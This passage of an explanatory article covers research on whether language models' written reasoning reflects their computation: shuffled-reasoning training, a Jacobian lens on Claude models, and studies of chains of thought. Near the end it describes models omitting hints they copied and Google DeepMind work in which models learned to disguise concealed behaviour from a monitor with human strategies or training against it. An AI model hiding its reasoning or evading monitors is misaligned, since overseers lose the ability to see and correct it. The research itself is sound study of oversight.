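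The benefit in those cases can't have come from a correct description of a search through the maze. Perhaps the extra tokens, whatever their content, gave the model more rounds of computation to work on the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more than correctness. When they shuffled only a small share of the searches, the model's accuracy fell, but it recovered as they shuffled more.

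After further training with reinforcement learning, the accuracy of the model trained on correct searches rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on the second type of maze, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended on the solution, so it did not encourage valid searches.

The content of written reasoning may still matter in some cases. The model trained on correct searches may have used their content, even though the other model did equally well without that help, because two models can reach the same level of performance by different methods.

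The result also may not carry over to a large chatbot. The small models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they had been trained on no English. Their words for adding and closing a cell appeared only in these searches, so those words had no ordinary meaning that shuffling could remove. A chatbot has learned "therefore" and "1,410" from an enormous amount of text in which such words affect what comes next. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B, which already knew English, and report largely similar results, but they acknowledge that its unknown earlier training makes those results harder to interpret. Training a model on irrelevant reasoning may also teach it to ignore what it writes, in which case we could infer little about a model that hasn't been trained this way.

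A more direct test is to alter the chain of thought an ordinary model has written and see whether its answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. According to Young, they found that the effect varied substantially from task to task. So the meaning of the written reasoning sometimes affects the answer, but in other cases the model would have given the same answer without it.

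### Words that a model is ready to say

A chain of thought may leave out things that the model represents in a form it could put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a report from Anthropic on its own Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations and asked whether the models reason with them.

They began by calculating how a small change in the activation at one layer affects the model's final activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts:

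J = average of (change in final activation ÷ small change in activation at the layer)

J is a matrix, since activations are vectors. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix that converts the model's final activation into token scores, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that such an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging is meant to remove effects that hold only in one text. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

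In the simplest experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "soccer" scored highly on the lens. When the researchers replaced the soccer component of the activations with an equal amount of rugby, the model named rugby. As with concept injection, this may only be steering, since the lens picks out whatever makes a word more likely.

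The tests of reasoning are more informative. The researchers gave the model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". In the middle layers, "spider" scored highly, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the "ant" component, the answer changed to "6". The method was built to find what makes a model say "spider", which doesn't guarantee that other parts of the model will use the same representation to count legs. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

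The spider component might already have contained part of the representation of "8". To check, the researchers compared the effects of swapping the animals and swapping the numbers directly. Swapping the animals had its effect in earlier layers, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has.

Not everything a model does depends on these representations. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap changed the model's reports without changing the information about the language that guided its writing.

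Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with the length of lines. When the model had to continue a text with regular line breaks, it broke the lines in about the right place, and no numbers appeared among the top-scoring words. When they asked it how long the lines were, numbers appeared. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties then changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not move the line breaks. They did not test Claude's account of 36 + 59, but these results suggest how such an account could go wrong, since a model can use information by one route and answer questions about it by another.

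The experiments with Spanish and with line lengths used only eight and 11 passages, respectively, and all of this work comes from the company that makes the models. The lens is also a crude tool for studying meaning. It has one component for each token, so "bank" gets the same component whether the text is about rivers or money. A researcher might infer the sense from "river" or "loan" nearby in the list, but then she is interpreting a set of words, much as the model's user does. The lens can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not how they fit together. Gurnee and colleagues also report that they can't make sense of some of its lists.

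They also tested whether these representations affect what a model writes about its own experience. When they removed the strongest ones, Claude's descriptions of its stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of what another person would feel on opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The removal changed how the model writes about experience in general, so the result gives no reason to think that its descriptions of itself come from observing itself.

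### When the steps have to be on the page

Removing these representations hardly affected performance on tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable or answering factual multiple-choice questions. It severely damaged performance on questions like the one about the spider, which need a silent intermediate step. In its plain-language account of the work, Anthropic wrote that Claude had "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is a stronger claim than the detailed results support. On school mathematics problems, the model's performance fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think that the written steps held what the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

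If a model cannot do a task without writing the steps, the steps it needs will be in the text in some form. This is the best reason not to dismiss chains of thought. But a model can copy an answer from a hint without mentioning the hint, so Chen's and Young's experiments looked for text that the model did not need to write to reach its answer.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in 2025 and tested it by giving models harder versions of the behaviour they might conceal. When the models needed written reasoning to carry out the behaviour, that reasoning revealed it. Models could learn to disguise what they were doing, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the system that monitored them. The results show that written reasoning can inform readers about the steps they most need to know, but not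 that it is a complete account of the computation. They also concern particular tasks, and do not establish what a model might do with more practice.

Models differ in which steps they have to write down. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 while writing only the answer, and the lens picked out 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. A model that can do more in its layers has to write down less, so its written reasoning could become less informative even if nobody trains it to hide anything.
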